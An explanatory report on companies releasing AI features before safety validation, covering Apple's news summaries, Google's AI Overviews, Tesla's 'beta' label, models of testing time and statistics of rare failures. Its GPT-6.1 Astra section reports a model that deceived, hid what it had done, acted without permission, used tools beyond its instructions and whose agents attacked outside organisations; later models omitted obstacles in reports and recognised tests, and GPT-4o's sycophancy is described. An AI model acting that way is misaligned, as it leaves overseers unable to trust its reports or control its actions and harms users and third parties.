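# Releasing AI features to consumers before safety validation and correcting them afterwards

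## What it means to release first and correct later

Some companies release an AI feature to the public before anyone has shown that it is safe enough for public use, and fix its faults as they appear. The practice extends from phones and search engines to chatbots and cars. Apple's summaries of news alerts are a small example. In late 2024 Apple began to roll out Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, one of which condensed several notifications into a line or two. That December some readers got a false alert, beside the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the BBC complained in December, Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer, and after further criticism Apple switched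 off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

Apple brought news notification summaries back in a beta of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes the revised version, which had italic text, a notice that Apple Intelligence had written the summary, and a way for users to report a concern. Apple later restored the feature for everyone and added a warning in red about possible errors. A month after that, 9to5Mac thought the summaries were performing better, though Apple had said little about what it had changed.

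### Validation and verification

Early release means making a feature available to the public before its safety validation is complete. Safety validation is the evidence a company gathers before general release to show that a product is acceptably safe for the people it will affect and under the conditions in which it will be used.

Whether a feature performs "acceptably" depends on how much error is tolerable. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted Apple to keep the summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright, head of AI for public services at the Alan Turing Institute, told the BBC that firms have no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model will never make things up. If he is right, the group's condition amounts to a ban on news summaries that no person has checked. Validation is a weaker requirement.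 Someone states what kind and rate of error is tolerable, then shows before launch that the product stays within that limit. People can disagree about where to set the limit, but a company needs one to validate its product, and the statements Apple gave the BBC didn't specify any.

Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which checks that a product meets its specification. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification checks the product against each written "shall" statement, while validation checks whether it does its intended job in its intended environment, in the hands of typical users. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. A news summariser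 could meet every requirement for length, speed and typeface and still turn a true headline into a false one. If the specification also required accuracy, somebody would have to choose headlines for the test, and checking whether they resemble the headlines readers will actually get would again be validation.

Validation can begin before a product is finished. NASA's guidance allows it at every phase of development, on models and under simulated conditions. It can also involve the public. Companies often run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version while others keep the old one. They can also use a staged rollout, which starts with a small share of users or places and expands if no serious fault appears. Both methods come before general release, so they can supply safety validation if the company measures the hazard in question during the trial. However, the people in the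 trial use the feature before that evidence exists, so a public trial is itself a small early release.

### Four situations

After a launch goes wrong, critics usually say the company didn't test the product, without distinguishing between four situations. These differ in what the company could have known and what would have prevented the harm.

- Nobody ran a relevant test. When OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their welfare), as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out.
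- The company ran tests, but they did not measure the hazard that mattered. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post of May 2024 about the AI answers in Google's search results, recounts evaluations on typical queries; the errors generally came on uncommon ones.
- A test raised a warning and the company released anyway. Some expert testers thought the same GPT‑4o update felt slightly off, and the company launched it on the strength of users' approval, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
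- Nobody could have found the hazard without wide use. Google found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the distinct queries that produced an AI Overview, and a random sample of a million queries would most likely contain no such case.

The rest of the report uses this division to sort hazards and tests, not products or companies, so a single update can appear twice.

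The hardest distinction to make is between a hazard that better-aimed testing would have caught and one that only use could reveal. Google's best-known error came on the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had typed that into Google before screenshots of the answer spread, so no sample of past searches would have contained it. Almost the only web page on the subject was a satirical piece republished by a geological software company. Google had also tried red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a product fail. In its post, the company attributed the surprise to scale: "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

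But a tester could have probed the same weakness without that particular question, by using a test set of absurd questions and joke pages. The web was full of satire and joking forum posts before the launch, and one such source led to the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's own repairs addressed the whole class of failure, with better detection of nonsensical queries and general limits on satire and user-written material. That class was probably foreseeable even though the exact failure probably was not, and the class matters more for judging a launch.

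Apple's case is harder to classify. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, argued that Apple should surely have caught such glaring errors before launch. If so, this was not a hazard that only wide use could expose, but Apple might have had no test for false headlines, had a poor one, or overridden the result of a good one. Outsiders can know which only if Apple publishes what it did, as OpenAI and Google have, at least in part.

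### From beta software to features for everyone

The practice grew out of an older software routine. Developers tested an alpha version in-house, gave a beta version to a larger group of outsiders, fixed the problems that turned up, and then shipped a final version. The outsiders generally knew the software was unfinished. For example, Apple sold the Mac OS X Public Beta in September 2000 for $29.95 as a separate product with an expiry date. It expired in May 2001, some weeks after the finished system came out.

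Downloadable patches made that order less strict. Once a company could fix a product by download after sale, it had less reason to hold the product back, and some internet firms kept theirs in "perpetual beta", never declaring them complete. Creative Bloq describes companies testing apps live on their users, and even shipping flawed hardware to be fixed later by new firmware, the software built into a device. Carmakers followed with the over-the-air update, a software change that the maker sends remotely to a vehicle or device.

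Companies still correct AI features after release, but they often no longer limit early versions to volunteers. In May 2024 Google announced AI Overviews for everyone searching in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week and more than a billion by the end of the year. Apple's notification summaries were optional, but The Verge's *iOS 18.3 is out with tweaks to AI notification summaries* reported that the January 2025 update that removed them for news also turned on Apple Intelligence by default on supported devices.

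After the errors about rocks and glue, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, told staff that the company would keep taking thoughtful risks, testing extensively and responding quickly to problems, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Her statement fairly describes the practice in a company's own terms. Such responses can be very quick. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week.

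### What is different about AI

Apple's list of changes for its January 2025 update, reprinted in MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025), includes an AI fault among ordinary ones. Apple made the calculator once more repeat the last operation when the user taps the equals sign again, and fixed a keyboard that might disappear during a typed request to Siri, its assistant. It switched off the AI news summaries instead of repairing them, listing them as "temporarily unavailable", and they did not reappear, even in a test version, until July.

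Part of the reason is that a language model learns its behaviour from a broad range of data, a process that OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* compares to training a dog. A programmer can look for the faulty line in a calculator's rules, but no line of code governs headlines about murder suspects, and a change that improves one behaviour can disturb another. Each change in the GPT‑4o update had looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspects that in combination they tipped the model toward flattery. Developers can also verify less when nobody has written down the full intended behaviour, so they have to rely more on validation.

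The inputs are also open-ended. Users can type any sentence into a search box or chat window, and a self-driving car can encounter almost any mixture of weather, signs and other people's driving. Testers can only try a sample of these inputs, and they have to guess in advance what it should include.

A single update can also reach hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT‑4o episode, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality could not suit them all. Ordinary web services also change for everyone at once, but one change to a chatbot can alter its answers on every subject people bring to it, including subjects nobody considered when making the change.

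### Two levels of driving automation

For cars, the scope of safety validation depends on whether a person or the automated system is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, two of which matter here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the human remains fully responsible for the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*. The driver must "constantly supervise", in the words of SAE International's *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021), and must steer, brake or accelerate as safety requires. This report uses "driver assistance" to mean a Level 2 system. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, despite its name. At Level 4, the system does all the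 driving within set conditions, such as a limited service area, and no human has to be ready to take over. This report calls a Level 4 system "driverless", and a driverless taxi needs one.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that a system's design assigns to the human and the machine, regardless of how well either performs. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Mahmood Hikmet, head of research at the automated-shuttle company Ohmio, warns in Popular Science's *The 6 terms you need to know to understand self-driving cars* against assuming that a higher level means a better system.

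Validation has to show that a driverless system is safe on its own within its area, whereas driver assistance has to be safe when used by typical drivers, some of whom will be bored, tired or too trusting. A trial with alert professionals at the wheel would do little to test that.

### What a beta label means

Companies often label an early release a "beta" or a "preview". When the BBC complained, Apple replied that Apple Intelligence features "are in beta" and that it was improving them with the help of user feedback, as quoted in iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. Such a label means that the company expects to find and fix faults, but it doesn't measure how often they occur or how much harm they do. It also reaches only some of the people a fault can hurt. An iPhone owner may have known that the summaries were experimental,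 but the BBC and Mangione had not agreed to take part in testing them.

Tesla's early use of "beta" shows how loosely the word can be tied to evidence. In July 2016, when the company was under criticism over its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "beta" meant any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Beta Will Be Complete After, Uh, One Billion Miles*. CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?* (2016) quotes him as saying that Autopilot was not beta software in the standard sense and that the word was there "explicitly so that drivers don't get comfortable". IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer* gives a different criterion, that Autopilot would stay in beta until it was ten times safer than a human driver.

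These definitions differ. A billion miles measures exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur, and is compatible with any crash rate. Keeping drivers wary is the purpose of a warning. "Ten times safer" is a safety claim that someone could check, but under that rule the public would be driving with the system until the check was finished.

Germany's motor vehicle authority, the KBA, said it would not authorise the Autopilot function if "beta" meant that the software was incomplete. Electrek's *Elon Musk clarifies the use of the word ‘beta’ for the Autopilot* presents Musk's explanation as a response to that objection. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Mike Ellims wrote in *a public beta phase ???* (Ellims, 2016) that the word seemed to be an attempt to influence how reliable drivers believed the system to be, rather than a sign that Tesla had designed or tested it badly.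 He added that outsiders had no real view of what Tesla did. On his account, the "beta" label does not show whether the system had been validated.

An opposing view holds that the dispute is about words. The Drive's *It's Not Just Tesla Autopilot, Everything Is in Beta* argues that practically every car ever made has been in beta, since manufacturers keep finding defects after sale, and that a "final release" has only ever meant a product ready for the public and due for updates. This accurately describes how products improve, but it leaves out how much the maker knew about the dangers at the time of sale. The article's main example is Cadillac's infotainment system, which engineers can keep improving from customers' complaints, whereas the first report of a steering or braking fault may be a crash.

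## Why companies release before validation is complete

During each further week of testing, a company earns nothing from the new product, some customers choose a rival's, and a team can't move on to other work. The extra week also gives the company a chance to find a fault before the public does. How long it tests depends on how these losses compare with that benefit, and on how much of the harm from a fault the company will have to pay for itself.

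### The decision as a calculation

Suppose that delay costs d dollars a week. Let H be the harm to expect if the company released the product today, and suppose that testing lowers this figure at a steady rate λ, so that H·e^(−λt) remains after t weeks. With λ = 0.2, a week of testing removes about 18% of whatever harm is left. The company bears a share s of the harm, a share that depends heavily on liability law, and users and bystanders bear the rest. The company then chooses t to minimise

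d·t + s·H·e^(−λt)

Testing pays for as long as another week saves the company more in harm than it costs in delay. The saving and the cost are equal when s·λ·H·e^(−λt) = d, which gives

t* = (1/λ) · ln(sλH/d)

If the answer is negative, the company does best to release at once.

Take a hypothetical product with d = $10 million, H = $200 million and λ = 0.2:

| Share of harm the company bears (s) | Weeks of testing | Expected harm after release | Company's own cost, delay included | Harm that others bear |
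|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | $50m | $119m | $0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | $100m | $85m | $50m |
| 0.25 | 0 | $200m | $50m | $150m |

The company that bears a quarter of the harm releases the product untested, even though it may fully understand the danger. Testing would at first reduce expected harm by $40 million a week, but the company would save only $10 million of that, and delay also costs it $10 million a week.

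For a company that starts out paying for all the harm its feature causes, a legal change that halves its liability (s) shortens testing by 3.5 weeks. A rival that doubles the cost of delay (d) shortens testing by the same amount.

The formula leaves out what users gain from having the product sooner. If a week's delay costs the company $10 million and costs users another $10 million in lost benefits, the best testing time for everyone together is 3.5 weeks. A company that pays for all the harm but counts only its own cost of delay would test for 6.9 weeks, which is too long. In general, a company releases too early if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits of speed, and too late if it is larger.

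The formula includes reputation only as part of s, although a bad launch can also damage a company's other products. It also represents competition as a fixed weekly cost, but rivals respond to what the company does.

The formula also assumes that the company knows H, but the company learns H partly by testing. If the company in the bottom row has underestimated the danger and H is really $800 million, its own interest alone would justify testing for about seven weeks. But its original estimate gives it no reason to test, so it doesn't find out before release that it should have waited.

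### How patching brings release forward

If a company can repair a product remotely, a fault has less time to do damage, so H falls. If quick patches halve H in the example to $100 million, the company that pays for all the harm tests for 3.5 weeks instead of 6.9. If they cut H to $50 million, it doesn't test at all. An early release therefore doesn't prove that a company is passing costs on to other people.

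Better patching may benefit the public less than one would expect. When it cuts H from $200 million to $100 million, the expected harm after release stays at $50 million. The company stops testing once another week would cost it more than it saves, which happens at the same level of remaining harm, d/(sλ), whatever the initial value of H. The company therefore uses the whole benefit of better patching to launch earlier. In this example, better patching reduces expected harm only once it is good enough that the company releases without testing.

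Patching also cannot undo harm that is complete before the patch arrives, such as a fatal crash. And makers cannot recall some products at all. In 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which users download and run on their own machines, for the second time in four weeks. Particle News reports that the company wanted extra safety tests because it could not retract the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, released a new model the same week. OpenAI's delay fits the formula, since H is higher without patching and more testing is therefore worthwhile.

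*Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a software monopolist that can release a buggy product early and patch it afterwards. Writing a patch costs roughly the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, and distributing another copy costs almost nothing, so the larger the market, the more it pays to sell first. Before over-the-air updates, each car repair required a visit to a garage, so the cost of a fix rose with the number of cars that needed it.

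*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) summarises another result from the same paper. Contrary to the usual complaint about software firms, the monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This may be because a seller that cannot collect the full value of its product to users has too little reason to hurry. The result does not carry straight over to AI features, because the model has no competing sellers and its buyers can refuse to pay full price if they expect bugs. People who are harmed by a product they didn't buy lack that leverage, as the BBC did with Apple when a false headline appeared beside its logo, and as pedestrians do with carmakers.

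In a 2012 paper, Zhengrui Jiang, Sumit Sarkar and Varghese Jacob found that a company that keeps testing after launch can release earlier, with more bugs still in the product, and yet have fewer failures over the product's lifetime. Gal-Or and colleagues explain that this is because testing continues while customers are already using the software.

An example with invented numbers makes this less surprising. Suppose a product stays in use for 100 weeks and testing removes faults at the rate used above. A company that tests for 6.9 weeks before release and then stops leaves a quarter of the faults in place for all 100 weeks. If it instead releases after 3.5 weeks and keeps testing and patching at the same rate, half the faults remain at release, but customers' total exposure to faults is only about a tenth as large. Waiting 6.9 weeks and then continuing to test and patch would halve that exposure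 again. The improvement therefore comes from the continued testing, which makes early release tolerable, and releasing early does not itself prevent any failures.

Companies can also pay outsiders to do some of the later testing. In a bug bounty programme, a firm rewards the first person who privately reports a security flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues model a race between hackers seeking these rewards and malicious ones, and find that a workable programme makes further delay less valuable, so the vendor releases earlier. They caution that this result holds within their model, and that a real company must be able to sort the reports and distribute safe fixes quickly. They recommend bounties as an addition to strong internal testing, and warn that AI can speed up drafting patches but also add to the work of checking reports.

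### Races between developers

None of these papers models how a close competitor increases what a company loses by delaying. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this for advanced AI. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

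When every team knows the others' skill, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3, and disaster follows 70% of the time. At e = 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6. Additional teams can make matters worse, partly because they tend to narrow the lead. Information can also make matters worse, because teams that know how strong their competitors are can cut their precautions exactly as far as they need to compete.

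This argument applies less strongly to consumer products because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the winner takes everything. Chatbot users can switch to a better model and switch back a month later, so a company that loses a launch race loses weeks of business and perhaps some users who get used to the rival, but not the whole market. Still, d depends on how close the nearest rival is, and a company with a comfortable lead can test for longer.

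*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models who should get access to an AI first, rather than when to release it. The AI can find security flaws, which helps both the people who patch software and the people who attack it. The AI company moves first by committing to a release plan. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit each flaw. The defender has to detect the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can sometimes get one by studying the patch. The company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus what the company loses by delaying public release.

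Giving attackers and defenders the better model at the same time doesn't help defenders and can hurt them, because attackers still have the shorter route. Withholding the model from both doesn't help either. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, the best plan is to give defenders access first and the public later. They cite a real case in which Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. OpenAI planned to do something similar with GPT-6 Astra in 2026 by giving a group of testers its advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

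The result is tentative because Landolt and colleagues estimated AI capability using a panel of language models in place of human experts, and because they built concern for the defender into the company's payoff. A company that gave that concern little weight would resemble the low-s company in the table and would have less reason to accept a delay. The result also concerns tools with two opposed groups of users, unlike a flattering chatbot, which would be no safer if defenders got it first.

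### What a week of delay costs an AI company

For AI companies, d has several parts, and the belief in being first is probably the best documented. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (The New York Times, 2023) describes an internal email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that it would be a fatal error at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. He was arguing for selling first, with a very high d and confidence that problems could be patched later. One executive's email doesn't prove that Microsoft skipped any particular test.

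Collecting usage data is another reason for a company to release early. Gal-Or and colleagues list both sales and learning as benefits of shipping sooner, since tests cannot reproduce everything real users do. A company that waits therefore goes without information that its competitors are already collecting. This information has commercial value even if the company uses it only to make the product more popular, whether or not the public benefits.

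Companies that sell subscriptions risk losing customers when they delay a release, because subscribers can leave easily. The software developer Manton Reece, in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026), expected the delay of an OpenAI model to disappoint customers who had already switched to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for its price and quality. At Tesla, the pay plan that shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025 includes a target of 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions. This target rewards selling the feature widely, and because it is public, investors can hold the company to it.

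Share prices can push a company to release early or to wait. In February 2023 Reuters spotted a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Google had brought Bard forward to compete with ChatGPT, as investors wanted, but they still punished the mistake. Such a loss raises s, the company's own share of the cost of a fault, but only for faults that embarrass it in public. A slow increase in some users' distress would not affect the share price in the same way.

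### Reports of compressed testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It is the best-known case of a launch date apparently determining how long testing lasted. That July, The Washington Post reported that safety team members had felt pressure to rush a new procedure for detecting catastrophic risks, which they fitted into a single week (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). According to the newspaper's sources, the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. People suing OpenAI over GPT-4o have since cited the schedule.

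OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also said it had held back some audio and video features for further safety work. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had been completed, but on a tight schedule. On these accounts OpenAI did test the model, and the dispute is over whether a week was enough and whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch. The tests looked for catastrophic risks, so running them for longer might not have caught the sycophancy that appeared in the GPT-4o update a year later.

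In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models, when they had once had months. One person testing o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Another, who had tested GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

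The company's answer could be right in principle, but outsiders who see only a shorter testing schedule can't tell whether automation or competition shortened it. If automation doubles λ in the earlier example to 0.4, the company that bears all the harm tests for 5.2 weeks instead of 6.9, and the expected harm after release falls from $50 million to $25 million. If competition doubles d instead, that company tests for only 3.5 weeks, and the expected harm rises to $100 million.

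Evidence of what the tests found and how much they covered would settle the dispute. The testers' complaints count against OpenAI's account because the testers saw the work, but they were anonymous and each probably saw only part of it. Automation also helps more with some tests than with others. A computer can put thousands of set questions to a model overnight, but an expert looking for an unfamiliar way to misuse the model still needs time to think.

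Published safety reports would help outsiders judge whether faster testing is as good as slower testing, but OpenAI does not produce one for every model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) noted that the GPT-4.1 models had been released without the usual system card, the document in which a developer describes its safety tests. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI may still have run the tests, but outsiders could not check their quality.

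### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want) and was more deceptive. It reportedly tried to hide what it had or had not done during a task (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It also went beyond its instructions. According to the Journal passage that Reece quotes, it would proceed without asking permission and sometimes use external tools and services even when that might be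 unsafe. These faults matter more in a model meant to work alone, and OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement at working alone.

Of the four situations set out earlier, this is the one in which a relevant test raised a warning and the company heeded it. OpenAI had gone ahead with the GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite some testers' unease, but that warning was weaker, being a feeling among a few experts rather than a set of poor scores. OpenAI had already shown some willingness to wait in 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the level it classes as critical.

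News that OpenAI was withholding its new model came one day before the company's developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes, and some users promised to move to Anthropic. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and could keep selling it. Each week of delay lost OpenAI only what it would have gained by replacing one strong model with a better one, which is much less than it would have lost with nothing to sell.

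Concern for its reputation may also have given OpenAI a reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had already attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had also gained access to Australian government medical data. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI seemingly failed to tell Australian officials for weeks. Young (2026), in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*, reports that the company was apologising for its response at the time of the Astra decision. Another incident, with a model already known to overstep its instructions, would have been hard to explain. This motive is an inference from the timing, though, and the reasons Jain gave were the test results.

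There is less evidence that business customers or the law played a part. Firms that give an agent access to their files and accounts have an obvious interest in an honest report of what it did, but neither Gangwar nor Jackson mentions pressure from them. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", and his main complaint is that no government had the power to assess the model and decide. He thinks OpenAI made a good decision but doubts that it, or competitors with even more reason to catch up, will keep doing so. He expects some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity for a frighteningly powerful product, but he points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

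Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision and asked for outside oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders could therefore see that H had gone up, but not by how much.

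OpenAI said that it would keep building versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the failings. On 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, at token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Customers had waited between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch for a new Astra.

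The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. For that reason Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. In a related point, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had told the Science Media Centre in September that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem.

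Jain had described GPT-6.1 Astra's failings by comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which is a weak standard for validation. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A successor could match GPT-6 Astra on every test without anyone having established that either model was acceptably safe. A decline from the previous model also did not always delay a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was less open about obstacles in its work than the model it replaced.

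## What testing before release can and cannot show

When nothing goes wrong in a test, the product may still cause harm, and the number of trials determines how common that harm could plausibly be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point about surgical complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written during a boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. They gave a simple formula for how common a complication might be even if it has not yet occurred in a series of operations.

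### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of causing harm, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. One trial passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, such a clean run would be unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

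(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed 600 operations without a death can say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 3/600, or one in 200. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 operations are too few to show that.

### How many miles a driverless car would need

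*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

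Even a safe car could easily fail this test. The chance of covering 275 million miles without a death is 5% for a car exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for a car with half the human death rate, and 74% for a car with a tenth of the human rate. If one death occurred, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

It takes much more driving to show that a car is better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all for 95% confidence:

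| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20%, for a car that matches human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

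The last row requires so many miles because chance affects the number of deaths. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% safer about 99, but chance alone could easily move the second figure by ten in either direction. With 5 billion miles, a company would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Human driving also changes during the testing. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched drivers of that year would have been much less safe than drivers in 2013.

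Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a low death rate by test driving before release. Waymo has since driven distances on the scale of the table's first row, but it reached them only after opening its service to the public. Crashes and injuries are common enough for a test fleet to measure, but a company can infer the risk of death from them only if the car's ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same as a human driver's. A car that has no minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry at high speed would look much safer than it is.

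### A chatbot test of 200,000 conversations

Chatbot developers can collect trials much faster than carmakers, but their products also reach far more exposure. Take a hypothetical chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. Its developer tests 200,000 conversations and checks every one correctly. On average the test will contain two dangerous answers, but the chance that it contains none is

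(1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

Suppose an AI feature gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, but the developer sees none in 200,000 test conversations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.5 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations. That limit is correct, but a billion conversations after release will still produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. To show that a billion conversations would produce fewer than ten, the developer would need 300 million test conversations without a dangerous answer.

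Most tests are much smaller than 200,000 conversations. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the hypothetical fault 99% of the time.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so asking each question once may miss harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness in word choice, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful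 answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached 64% with repetition, so the difference between the two models appeared only with repeated testing.

Statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 100 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. Their estimates were as good as those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

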